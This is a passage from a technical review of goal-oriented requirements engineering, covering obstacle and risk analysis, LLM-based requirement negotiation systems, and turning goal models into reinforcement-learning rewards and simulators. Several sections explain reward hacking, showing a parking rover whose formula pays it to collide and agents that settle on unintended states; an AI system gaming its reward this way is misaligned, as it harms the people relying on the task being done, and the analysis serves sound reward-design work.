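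Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on London's ambulance dispatching system, which failed twice in late 1992. They reconstructed its goals from the official inquiry report and derived obstacles to each leaf goal. These obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. This shows that the method can express real failures, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted them, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier were working from a report about those failures.

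### Responding to an obstacle

Once the analyst knows that a bed could block the corridor, there are several ways to respond:

| Strategy | Change to the model | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Achieve the parent goal through different subgoals | Send medicine by pneumatic tube |
| Agent substitution | Give the goal to another agent | Have a porter carry the medicine |
| Prevention | Add the goal that the obstacle never occurs | Forbid staff to leave beds in the corridor |
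| Reduction | Make the obstacle rarer | Charge departments for abandoned beds |
| Restoration | Add the goal of recovering after the obstacle occurs | Have the robot call someone to move the bed |
| Weaker goal | Promise less | Guarantee ten minutes only while the corridor is clear |
| Mitigation | Limit the consequences | Warn the nurse that the dose will be late |

The analyst can also accept the obstacle if it does little harm. Van Lamsweerde and Letier want analysts to make these decisions while people are still discussing goals. A programmer who discovers the obstacle later can add an error message, but it may be too late to give the job to a porter.

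Weakening one goal can require changes to others. If the robot has to arrive only when the corridor is clear, achieving the subgoals no longer guarantees delivery. Somebody else must then take responsibility for keeping the corridor clear, or the hospital must weaken the delivery goal too. Mitigation can sometimes achieve the parent goal even though a subgoal fails. For example, if a mine's pump can't cope with a sudden flood, an alarm that gets the miners out in time still achieves the goal that nobody drowns.

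Every new goal can have its own obstacles, so the analysis continues until the remaining risks are acceptable. Judging whether they are acceptable requires estimating how likely and how harmful each obstacle is, which van Lamsweerde and Letier left outside the scope of their paper.

### Goals that clash only in some circumstances

Two goals can each be achievable and still get in each other's way. Flat contradictions are fairly rare in requirements, according to van Lamsweerde. More often the goals are compatible until some further condition arises, which he calls a boundary condition. Goals that have one are "divergent". For two goals and a boundary condition $B$,

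$$\{G_1, G_2, B, \mathit{Dom}\} \models \mathit{false}$$

One such pair is the robot's delivery goal, now with a limit of 30 minutes, and its goal of standing still near people. To find the boundary condition, the analyst negates the delivery goal and regresses the negation as before, but using the other goal as well as facts about the setting. The delivery fails if the medicine stays outside the ward for 30 minutes. It stays outside if the robot carrying it stands still there, and the robot must stand still if a person is near. The boundary condition is that somebody stays within a metre of the loaded robot, outside the ward, for 30 minutes after an order. Under this condition, the robot can achieve either goal but not both.

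An obstacle is a boundary condition with only one goal, so similar remedies apply to both obstacles and conflicts. The robot could ask the person to step aside, or the hospital could allow more time. But a conflict may also be between different people's wishes, and logic cannot determine whether the nurse's deadline or the visitor's safety should take priority.

### Estimating whether the robot will deliver

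*A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2012) added a way to estimate likelihood and severity. The analyst calculates each goal's estimated probability of satisfaction from its obstacles and takes its required probability from a regulation or the customer. The severity of a violation is the required probability minus the estimated one. Only cases in which the goal applies count, so hours when nobody orders anything don't raise a robot's estimated probability.

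Suppose that the robot collects the medicine successfully for 95% of orders, that the corridor is clear 90% of the time, and that nothing else goes wrong. If the two are independent, the probability of delivery is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

The hospital requires a delivery probability of 0.95, so the severity is 0.095. Perfect collection would raise the probability only to 0.90, so the hospital has to address the corridor blockages. Suppose it opens a second route that lets the robot get through on 80% of the blocked trips. The robot then gets through with probability $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.98$, and delivery succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.931$. To reach the target, the probability of collection must also rise to $0.95 / 0.98$, or about 0.97. If the delivery goal has a deadline, the 80% should include only trips that arrive on time.

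Cailliau and van Lamsweerde treat subgoals as independent if their refinement is consistent and has no redundant parts. But these logical properties don't rule out a common cause of failure, such as a busy hour that delays the pharmacist and fills the corridor with people. Depending on how the failures overlap, the original design could succeed 85% to 90% of the time, and the design with the detour 93% to 95%. The hospital can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the robot gets through on trips for which collection succeeded. Multiplying that rate by the collection rate gives the exact overall success rate.

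The same calculation applies to larger trees. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde use the example of an ambulance service that must reach 95% of incidents within 14 minutes. In their illustrative figures, 20% of ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, 10% have a broken GPS, and 95% of the crews with both problems get lost, so $0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.95$, or 1.9%, of ambulances get lost this way. Adding traffic jams, breakdowns and failures earlier in the process lowers the estimated share of incidents reached on time to 92.77%. The calculation also shows which obstacles to tackle first. If only one of getting lost, traffic jams and breakdowns could happen, the service would stay above 95%, but getting lost and traffic jams together bring it down to 93.20%.

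Their larger trial, a carpooling service with 32 goals and 75 obstacles, shows how sensitive such results can be. Raising the probability that a passenger cancels from 0.85% to 0.95% took the service from 0.10 percentage points above its target to 0.57 points below it, and few companies know their cancellation rate that precisely. The effect is also suspiciously large. A cancellation can ruin a ride only once, but the obstacle affects many leaf goals, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent probably counts the same cancellation several times.

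### Comparing alternatives

The hospital still has to decide whether a porter should bring the medicine to the robot, which saves delivery time but takes up staff time. A quick way to compare such options is to label their effects on each softgoal as ++, +, − or −−, much like "make", "help", "hurt" and "break" in iStar, then trace those effects up the graph. The technique comes from John Mylopoulos, as van Lamsweerde recounts in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*.

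Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues gave precise rules for working out the labels. Each goal has two labels, one for the evidence that it is satisfied and one for the evidence that it is denied, and each label can be full, partial or none. An AND-refined goal takes the weakest evidence of satisfaction among its subgoals and the strongest evidence of denial. An OR-refined goal does the reverse. A ++ link passes on evidence of satisfaction at full strength, while a + link passes on partial evidence at most. A − link turns evidence that one goal is satisfied into partial evidence that another is denied.

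If short delivery times and free staff both help the softgoal "good service", the porter option produces partial evidence both for and against it. The labels show this trade-off but don't resolve it, so an analyst who wants a decision can replace them with scores and weights. Suppose the porter option scores 0.9 for delivery time and 0.3 for staff time, and the option without a porter scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the option without a porter is better, by 0.65 to 0.60. If delivery time has a weight of 0.6, the porter option is better, by 0.66 to 0.60. Van Lamsweerde recommends basing the scores on measurable quantities, which makes them less subjective, but people can still disagree about the weights.

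Different propagation rules can also rank designs differently from the same numbers. For example, design A might load successfully 90% of the time and then reach the ward 90% of the time, while design B has rates of 99% and 88%. If the parent goal's score is the lower of the two rates, A ranks higher, with 0.90 against 0.88, but if it is their product, B ranks higher, with 0.87 against 0.81. With only three labels, both designs are "partial" and tie.

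These rules rest on different assumptions about failure. The product is correct if loading and driving fail independently. The minimum is correct if the failures overlap as much as possible, so that the less frequent one happens only on trips that would have failed anyway. A weighted average lets a high score offset a low one, which is reasonable for softgoals but misleading for steps in a sequence. With equal weights, a robot that always loads the medicine but never reaches the ward would score 0.5.

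Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) argued that earlier frameworks led to limited conclusions because they defined goals too vaguely to measure and lacked rules for how one goal affects another. Their method starts from quantities such as delivery time. The analyst estimates a probability distribution for the time each part of a delivery takes, such as preparation, driving and waiting at the door, and combines these into a distribution for the total time. The degree of satisfaction can then be measured, for example as the share of deliveries that take less than 30 minutes.

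This figure can reverse a ranking based on averages. A robot that takes 15 minutes on 90% of trips and 60 minutes on the rest averages 19.5 minutes, which is faster than a robot that always takes 28. But only the 28-minute robot meets a target of completing 95% of trips within 30 minutes. According to Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, working with whole distributions gives accurate estimates but requires fairly complex calculations, and they designed their own method to be simpler.

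### Language models that draft and negotiate goals

All of this takes a lot of expert time, and researchers have begun to use language models for parts of it. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses five copies of one model with different instructions. Each copy writes requirements from a short project description and represents one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or ethics and regulation. A coordinator selects pairs of requirements with similar wording, and the model classifies each pair as redundant, competing for a resource, or logically incompatible. The copies then negotiate for up to three rounds, and the system arranges the results into a KAOS-style hierarchy.

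In the main example, the safety agent's limit for a self-driving car to combine and check its sensor data is 500 milliseconds, and the efficiency agent's limit is 30. The solution combines a fast check within 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases, a slower background check for anomalies, and a fallback that lets the car keep planning in the meantime. This resembles goal substitution because it replaces the disputed goal with different subgoals.

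Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five project descriptions of 58 to 323 words, against their own reconstructions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev. QUARE produced an average of 35 requirements per project, MARE 24 and iReDev 28. QUARE's requirements covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in industry standards, compared with about 48% for the other two. But only QUARE includes a step that looks up those standards, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of negotiation.

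Negotiation resolved 25% of the conflicts that QUARE detected, while MARE resolved 66.7% of its own. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many, so on these figures it resolved about 1.2 times as many conflicts as MARE and left about seven times as many open, to be merged later according to priority weights. The paper also reports that negotiation preserved the original meaning perfectly, but no other result was possible, because that stage records decisions without changing the text.

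A language model acting as judge scored QUARE's requirements 4.97 out of 5 for how easily someone could verify them, against 3.95 for both rivals. Two people who scored a sample of 74 requirements found a much smaller difference, with 4.27 for QUARE against 4.00 and 4.05. The study includes no significance tests. Every run used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

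The follow-up system, *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), records why each requirement was kept. It treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that can attack others, following a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Under the cautious version of the rule for accepting arguments, the system accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if previously accepted arguments defeat all its attackers.

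The sensor example shows a weakness in this approach. The efficiency agent's criticism and the safety agent's first revision attack the original 500-millisecond proposal, but later arguments defeat both. Because the final revision does not attack the original proposal directly, the rule accepts the original again, alongside the final revision. A later step merges the two and keeps the new design, so the formal rule alone does not determine the outcome.

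Three raters gave ArgRE's justifications an average of 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for the same system without argumentation. However, they saw graphs and explanations for ArgRE but only a list of requirements for the other system, and their agreement was low (0.33, where 1 is perfect). Only 40.9% of accepted requirements had a complete record back to the original proposal. The figure was lowest for the self-driving car, at 19%, although auditors most need such a record for safety-critical systems. Coverage of the standards also fell from 98.2% to 84.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the exclusion of intermediate proposals.

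ArgRE checks that the goal hierarchy has no loops or missing links, but these checks do not establish that the subgoals entail their parent goal, which KAOS requires. Cheng and colleagues also did not test whether the requirements were right for the systems they described. They leave that to a future study with experts in each field.

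## Turning a goal model into a reward function or a simulator

Even a goal model that has passed every check is written for people, but a learning agent needs a reward function and an environment to practise in. GO4RES compiles a goal model's tree of goals into a reward function, while iStar-RL turns an extended i* goal diagram into a simulator that also calculates the reward.

Designers usually write reward functions by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward combines points for surviving and moving forward with a penalty for effort. In many applications the designer starts with only a description of what people want, and turning it into numbers takes a lot of expert time. A bad translation can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend.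 A goal model already contains the description in an organised form, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Compiling the tree into a formula

*GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) uses a variant of KAOS and illustrates it with a small rover that has to learn to park. An AND-refinement splits the root goal into four weighted subgoals: park properly in an open space (weight 1), avoid collisions (3), finish quickly (1), and find a space with enough room for disabled parking (0.5).

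Each leaf goal has a utility function, code that reads a sensor and returns a number between 0 and 1. The rover tries to minimize the total, so lower numbers are better. If a quantity should be large, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the method uses one minus its value.

The method then works upwards from the leaves. At an AND node, it divides each weight by the sum of the weights and adds up the weighted values. At an OR node, it multiplies each value by its weight and takes either the minimum or the maximum, whichever the developer has specified. For the rover, this produces

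$$
\begin{aligned}
C = {} & \tfrac{1}{5.5}\left[\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 d\right] + \tfrac{3}{5.5}\left[\tfrac12 \min\big(0.3(1-\ell),\; 1-r\big) + \tfrac12 b\right] \\
& + \tfrac{1}{5.5}\,t + \tfrac{0.5}{5.5}\,v
\end{aligned}
$$

The 5.5 is the sum of the four branch weights. In the parking branch, $a$ is the rover's angle to the painted lines and $d$ is its distance from the centre of the space. In the collision branch, $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest object measured by the lidar (a laser scanner), $r$ is the distance measured by the forward radar, and $b$ is the pressure on the bumper. The last two terms are the elapsed time $t$ and the number $v$ of vehicles next to the chosen space.

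A developer could write this formula without a goal model, but the tree makes it easier to see where each term comes from. For a crowded car park, the developer might reduce the weight on keeping a distance and increase the weight on the bumper, then regenerate the formula without editing code. Chan and colleagues call this tuning "reward shaping", a term that elsewhere in reinforcement learning usually means adding rewards that guide the agent towards its goal.

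Their second demonstration does the reverse, turning an existing formula into a tree. Engineers had used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to find an antenna for NASA's ST5 mission. The formula that scored each design had three terms for reflected signal and two for gain. It raised one reflection term to the fifth power to penalise bad designs heavily. Chan and colleagues drew a leaf goal for each term, then put the reflection goals under one new parent and the gain goals under another.

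They present the regrouped formula as equivalent to the original, but it is equivalent only because the weights in this example are not normalised. Under the rover's rule, five equal leaves directly below the root would each have a weight of 1/5. After regrouping, each reflection goal would have a weight of 1/6 and each gain goal 1/4. An extra level of AND-refinement does not change what satisfies the root in KAOS, but in GO4RES it can change the weights and therefore what the agent learns, even if the developer only meant to tidy the diagram.

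### When a collision pays

Like the weighted averages that analysts use to compare designs, the rover's formula lets a good result on one subgoal make up for a bad one on another, even at an AND node. Chan and colleagues give no worked values for the rover, but their formula is easy to try with sample values.

Suppose the rover hits something with a bumper pressure of 0.3. This adds $\tfrac{3}{5.5} \times \tfrac12 \times 0.3$, or about 0.082, to the cost. If the collision lets the rover finish 0.5 sooner on the scaled clock, the cost also falls by $0.5/5.5$, or about 0.091. The rover therefore gets a lower total cost by hitting the obstacle, even though avoiding collisions has by far the largest weight in the tree.

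That comparison uses a single reading of the formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reading at every step and tries to minimise the sum of the readings, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 100 steps and ends when the rover has parked. Ignoring discounting, the time term adds up to about 9.2 over 100 steps but only 2.3 over 50. Pressing against a neighbouring car with a pressure of 0.3 for all 50 steps adds 4.1, so the rover's total would be about 6.4, still lower than 9.2.

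The OR node has a different fault. The lidar has a weight of only 0.3, perhaps because fog makes it less reliable, and the radar has a weight of 1. Suppose the lidar reports a scaled distance of 0.5 and the radar reports an object much closer, at 0.1. The two values are $0.3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.15$ and $1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.9$. The node takes the minimum, 0.15, so the less trusted lidar hides the nearby object that the radar detected.

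This is not just an unlucky choice of numbers, because the lidar's value can never exceed 0.3. The radar can therefore affect the result only when it reports a distance above 0.7, so the formula takes the better sensor into account only when that sensor reports a clear path. A low weight makes a sensor matter less in a weighted sum, but in a minimum of costs it makes the sensor's report look better and therefore more likely to be chosen.

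Chan and colleagues chose the minimum to keep the rover far from the nearest object that either sensor detects. Taking the maximum would work better here, since it gives 0.9. But if only the lidar detects a close object, at 0.1, while the radar reports 0.8, the weighted maximum is just 0.27. More fundamentally, the rover has to keep clear of objects both around it and in front of it, so the two sensors are not alternatives. How much to trust a sensor is also separate from how much its goal matters, and a single weight cannot represent both.

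GO4RES is so far a proposal with demonstrations. Chan and colleagues did not train the rover or compare the generated formula with a handwritten one, and they leave the formal definition of their aggregation rules to another paper. An expert must still choose the goals and weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses language models for part of this work. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. Through conversation, they identify objectives, keep the ones that can be measured from the agent's observations, and turn them into Python functions. The method then combines these functions linearly, so a high score on one objective can still offset a low score on another.

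### What happens in training

Schwan and Glesner trained an agent with a similar method in *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification* (2025). Each leaf goal is a region of states. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it enters the region and −1 when it leaves, so it can't build up reward by going in and out. An AND node adds its subgoals' rewards, with equal weights by default. A training episode ends in success only when all the subgoals hold at the same time, so in this respect AND keeps its usual meaning.

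Schwan and Glesner tested the method on four standard control problems with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and trained ten agents for each version of each problem. In one problem, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it nearly still. When this was a single goal, eight of the ten agents learned it. They then split it into two subgoals, "upright" and "nearly still", and half the agents learned to keep the pendulum still in the wrong position.

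The refinement was logically correct but made learning less reliable. A likely reason is that a pendulum hanging straight down already satisfies "nearly still", so the agent has to give up that reward before it can earn the one for position. An extra reward for moving closer to the top helped, but the agents met both goals consistently only after Schwan and Glesner set the weights by hand to 0.8 for position and 0.2 for keeping still.

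On a lunar landing problem, splitting the goal did help, because the agents learned too little from a reward for complete success alone. Here too, many agents settled for a stable flight away from the landing site until Schwan and Glesner adjusted the weights. On a third problem, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. When the agents were rewarded for getting the car closer to the top, they learned to keep it still at the bottom. Schwan and Glesner conclude that developers should expect to revise a goal tree several times, and sometimes undo a refinement. That seems right, but it also means that reward design with a goal tree still involves trial and error.

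### Keeping hard goals out of the sum

The developer could try to prevent the rover's collisions by increasing the weight on avoiding them. Suppose the developer wants to rule out any knock with a pressure of at least 0.05, even if it saves all the available time. Based on single readings, the weight $w$ must satisfy $w \times \tfrac12 \times 0.05 > 1$, so it must be above 40. The other three branches would then share about 6% of the total, which would leave the rover little incentive to park well, and a softer knock could still be worthwhile.

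A threshold that counts any contact as 1 works better, because the penalty for contact is then $\tfrac{3}{5.5} \times \tfrac12$, or about 0.27, and the time term can offset at most 0.18. But if the contact also pushes the rover into a better position in a better space, the three other branches can together offset up to 0.45.

Replacing the sum with the largest single cost doesn't solve the problem either. If a collision with a cost of 0.3 reduces the time cost from 0.6 to 0.1, the largest cost falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The underlying mistake is that GO4RES treats every leaf goal as a softgoal. It makes sense to trade "finish quickly" against other softgoals, but "do not collide" should be a constraint.

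Schwan and Glesner let the developer set such constraints by specifying which actions are forbidden in which states and how many violations to allow. Each violation reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the attempt ends when the allowance runs out. The number of violations left becomes part of the state, as the Markov assumption requires.

Copying this rule unchanged into the rover's formula would be risky. Every term in that formula is a penalty, so crashing might be the quickest way for the rover to avoid further penalties. The crash would need a final penalty larger than any the rover could avoid by ending the attempt early. Even then, the formula uses only the current sensor values, so it could not express a goal that depends on the order of events. Researchers use devices such as reward machines for such goals.

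### Goal models with uncertain outcomes

A reward function is useful only if the agent has an environment to train in. Developers of a parking rover can use a physics simulator, but there is no ready-made simulator for a firm's suppliers or a university's travel office. The goal model can serve as the simulator if it records what might happen when somebody carries out a task.

*Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models* (Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos, 2022) extends iStar 2.0 in this way. In its main example, a researcher has to book a last-minute trip before she knows whether her university will pay for it. She can buy refundable or non-refundable tickets, apply online or on paper, and send the application to a committee or to the head of her department. Each task has several possible effects, each with a probability that can depend on earlier choices. For instance, the committee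 approves 90% of paper applications but only 50% of online ones.

Outcomes also determine how far each quality is satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher gives weights of 0.3 to low cost, 0.2 to efficiency, 0.3 to privacy and 0.2 to avoiding a loss. If an outcome scores 0.7, 0.19, 0.8 and 1 on these qualities, its total utility is

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.19 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.688$$

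This is another weighted sum, but it covers only qualities. The researcher receives the utility after a final action that is possible only if the root goal has been met. Otherwise she gets zero, so privacy can't make up for a missing ticket.

To find the best plan, Liaskos and colleagues translate the model into DT-Golog, a programming language for agents whose actions have uncertain results. Each task becomes an action the agent can choose, and each effect becomes a "nature action" that occurs by chance in response. The facts that effects can change, such as whether the tickets are booked, become "fluents", whose truth depends on what has happened so far. An AND-refinement becomes a program that carries out all its parts in any permitted order, and an OR-refinement becomes a choice between parts. The DT-Golog interpreter then computes the policy with the highest expected utility.

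With the weights above, the best policy is to buy refundable tickets, apply online and go to the head of department. It succeeds 66% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.55. Applying to the committee on paper would raise the chance of success to 77% but lower the expected utility to 0.46, mainly because the researcher would rather not tell a committee about her plans. So the model does allow a trade-off between qualities and the *chance* of meeting the root goal. An analyst who finds this unacceptable can set DT-Golog to maximise the probability of success instead.

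Liaskos and colleagues also measured how much each weight could change before the best policy changed. If the weight on avoiding a loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1, with the others scaled up to compensate, the researcher should switch to non-refundable tickets. The check is valuable because people can rarely justify the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, and users of GO4RES could run a similar one on their own weights.

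Exact calculation becomes slow as the model grows. On randomly structured models, DT-Golog needed about a second for 50 goals and tasks, six minutes for 60 and nearly five hours for 70. It found no answer for 80 within the five-hour limit.

### The furniture maker's simulator

The same model can act as a simulator. An agent tries a task, the program draws one of the task's effects at random, and the agent learns from the result without being told the probabilities. Liaskos, Khan and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Goal-based Generation of Reinforcement Learning Domain Simulations* (2022) for models that are too large to solve exactly, and as a way to compare learning algorithms on a problem with a known answer. They developed the idea into iStar-RL, which *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates with a firm that makes furniture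 to order.

For each order, the firm first obtains wood and then makes the product. Domestic wood costs more, but foreign wood may arrive late or never. The firm's own craftspeople may produce poor work, while a specialist subcontractor is more precise but charges more and accepts only domestic wood. The choice of wood therefore limits who can make the product, and a late delivery may change which option is best.

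A "goal run" is one attempt at the root goal. It ends when the firm has met the goal or when no further task is possible. For example, if foreign wood never arrives, the firm can't start manufacturing and the run ends in a deadlock. As effects occur, they add to or subtract from qualities such as the firm's reputation. Domestic wood that arrives on time adds 1 to reputation and a badly made product subtracts 1, so a run with both leaves it at 0. Wood that never arrives subtracts 5.

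An episode, the unit of training, can contain several runs, which matters when one run affects the next. In a second example, a controller decides every five minutes whether to switch the heating on, and its wireless signal sometimes gets lost. The room's temperature carries over from one decision to the next, so the episode covers four runs, or 20 minutes.

The simulator has two parts. One computes information about the translated model, such as which tasks are possible after a given history. The other connects the model to Gym, a standard interface that most learning software can use. When the agent chooses to order foreign wood, the simulator checks that the task is possible, looks up the probabilities of its effects, and randomly selects one accordingly. It then returns the new state, the reward, and whether the episode is over. If the task is impossible, nothing happens, although the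 developer can add a penalty.

Here the goal tree determines what the agent can do and when a run has succeeded, whereas in GO4RES it determines the score. An OR-refinement lets the agent choose one option, and it can't try another in the same run. An AND-refinement sets a condition for success, so doing well on a quality can't make up for a missing subgoal. However, the reward depends only on the qualities, and a deadlock ends a run just as success does. The modeller must therefore penalise failure heavily, as the furniture model does with its loss of 5 for wood that never arrives.

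The timing of the reward may also be flawed. The earlier method gives a reward only once, at the final action, to avoid counting anything twice. In iStar-RL, as Liaskos and colleagues describe it, the agent receives the *total* value so far after every action. Suppose reputation is the only quality. If the wood arrives on time and the product then turns out badly, the totals are 1 and then 0. A learner that adds up its rewards gets 1, even though the firm's reputation did not improve overall. Rewarding only the change in the total, first 1 and then −1, would give the correct sum of 0.

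### How close the learners came

Liaskos and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, A2C, DQN and PPO, on their simulators. They report the average reward of each, and of an agent that acts at random. In the "continuous" versions, the agent sees the levels of certain qualities instead of a list of facts marked true or false.

| Model | Runs per episode | A2C | DQN | PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
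| Ordering material | 1 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.773 |
| Ordering material | 2 | 1.711 | 1.712 | 1.715 | 1.466 |
| Making the product | 1 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.465 | 0.058 |
| Making the product | 2 | 0.946 | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.065 |
| Organising travel | 1 | 0.789 | 0.694 | 0.788 | 0.059 |
| Heating | 4 | −1.36 | −1.37 | −1.36 | −5.041 |
| Making the product, continuous | 1 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.048 | −78.42 |
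| Making the product, continuous | 2 | 0.286 | 0.667 | 0.325 | −90.95 |
| Heating, continuous | 4 | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.37 | −5.00 |

All the trained agents did better than the random ones. The huge gaps in two of the continuous rows are misleading, though, because the random agent's score there includes a penalty for deadlocks.

The paper also states that in all cases the algorithms "converged close to the optimal reward". This is believable for ordering material and for heating, where all three algorithms scored nearly the same. It is not true of making the product twice in an episode. A2C averaged 0.946, so the best possible reward must be at least about that high, and DQN and PPO reached only three-quarters of A2C's score. In the continuous version, DQN scored 0.667, more than twice as much as either of the others. PPO also learned very little in the continuous version with one run, scoring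 0.048 when the other two scored over 0.45.

Some of these differences may come from the amount of training. DQN trained for 80,000 steps on the discrete product model with two runs, but for 150,000 on the easier version with one run. On the continuous version with two runs, DQN trained for 4.5 million steps and the other algorithms for 70,000. The table shows that a correct simulator doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it doesn't show which algorithm is best, because it gives one figure per algorithm and no measure of how much results varied between training sessions.

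In 2022, Liaskos and colleagues made it a priority to find out whether learning is ever more effective and efficient than solving the model with DT-Golog. The later experiments don't settle this, because their models have only 12 to 29 elements and DT-Golog had already solved models with 40 goals and tasks in less than two seconds. Only models too large for DT-Golog would justify learning, and nobody has yet reported results for those.

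### Choosing a method

The choice between a reward function and a simulator depends mostly on what the developer already has. For the hospital robot's driving, a physics simulator is available and only the reward is missing. A GO4RES-style tree is a reasonable way to organise the reward, provided that only softgoals such as delivery time go into the weighted sum. Braking near people should be a constraint, with a penalty for violating it that is too large for fast delivery to offset.

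The hospital's other decisions suit iStar-RL better. When an order comes in, somebody has to decide whether to interrupt the pharmacist or wait for the next batch, and whether to send the robot or a porter. These are separate tasks with uncertain results, and the hospital's records may be good enough to estimate the probabilities. If the model is small and the probabilities are known, DT-Golog can calculate the best policy without training. Learning is worthwhile when the model is too large for that or includes continuous quantities, such as the robot's battery level.

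If the probabilities are guesses, a policy learned in the simulator will be only as good as those guesses. The hospital could train the agent under several plausible sets of probabilities and see whether its decisions change. With either method, the hospital should also score a few imaginary outcomes by hand before training, including some that everyone agrees are bad. For the parking rover, this check takes two lines of arithmetic and shows that the rover would gain reward from a collision.

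## Specifying goals that depend on order and memory

The corridor robot has to fetch medicine from cell 1 before it goes to the ward in cell 5, so in cell 3 it must move left if it doesn't have the medicine and right if it does. If the robot can observe only its position, a deterministic policy always moves it in the same direction from cell 3. If that direction is right, the robot never reaches cell 1, and if it is left, the robot never reaches the ward.

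Including the load in the state solves the problem if a sensor can measure the load, but often no sensor can detect what has already happened. For example, a robot that has to inspect two rooms and then return to its charger gets the same camera image in the corridor whether it has inspected both rooms or neither. In such cases, the designer has to add a memory and decide what to store in it.

### Reward machines

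Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed a memory in the form of a finite-state machine that also sets the reward. The designer first lists a set $\mathcal{P}$ of relevant events, and a labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ reports which of them occur when action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. A simple reward machine is then a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle, \qquad \delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

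$U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state, and $F$ is a set of terminal states that end the attempt. Given the current machine state and the events of the latest step, $\delta_u$ determines the next machine state and $\delta_r$ determines the reward. Several events can occur in one step, so the machine takes as input a subset of $\mathcal{P}$, and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all such subsets. In the full version, $\delta_r$ assigns a reward function to each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force the robot uses.

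The hospital robot needs two events and three machine states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | Robot enters cell 1 | Carrying | 0 |
| No medicine | Anything else | No medicine | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot enters cell 5 | Delivered (terminal) | 1 |
| Carrying | Anything else | Carrying | 0 |

For an observer who sees only positions, the reward is not Markov, because entering cell 5 sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. It becomes Markov once the machine runs alongside the environment and the policy receives the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ of position and machine state. The pairs form an ordinary MDP:

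$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any standard algorithm can learn a policy for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best values follow by working backwards from the delivery:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | – | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
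| Carrying | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | – |

The value at the start is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, the same as when the state included the load. Values rise towards the left in the first row and towards the right in the second, so the best direction in cell 3 now depends on the machine state.

A reward machine can also express goals about what happens on the way, such as keeping the medicine below 8 degrees. The designer adds a "too warm" event that moves the machine from "carrying" to a second terminal state with no reward.

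### Learning about every stage from one step

The designer has written down how the reward works, so the learning algorithm can use that information too. After each step, Toro Icarte and colleagues' main method works out what would have happened in every machine state $\bar u$ and stores one experience for each:

$$\{\langle s, \bar u, a, \delta_r(\bar u, L(s,a,s')), s', \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s')) \rangle : \bar u \in U\}$$

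Suppose the robot moves from cell 4 into the ward before it has fetched anything. It gets no reward, but the algorithm also records that the same move while carrying medicine would have earned 1. The robot can therefore start learning to deliver before it has ever picked anything up. Combined with Q-learning on a finite problem, the method (called CRM) converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. CRM assumes that a move has the same effect on the environment in every machine state. If a loaded robot skids where an empty one doesn't, the environment state must include the load, or the imagined experiences will be wrong.

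In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tests, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, it completed about nine laps per attempt by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM still did no better than chance after 30 million steps. CRM was unreliable on a second task, in which the robot had to reach a distant point by way of four others, because attempts at one stage rarely completed a later one by accident. A variant that trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine did best on this second task but managed only about six laps on the first. Each policy finished its stage as fast as possible, so the robot overshot the turning points.

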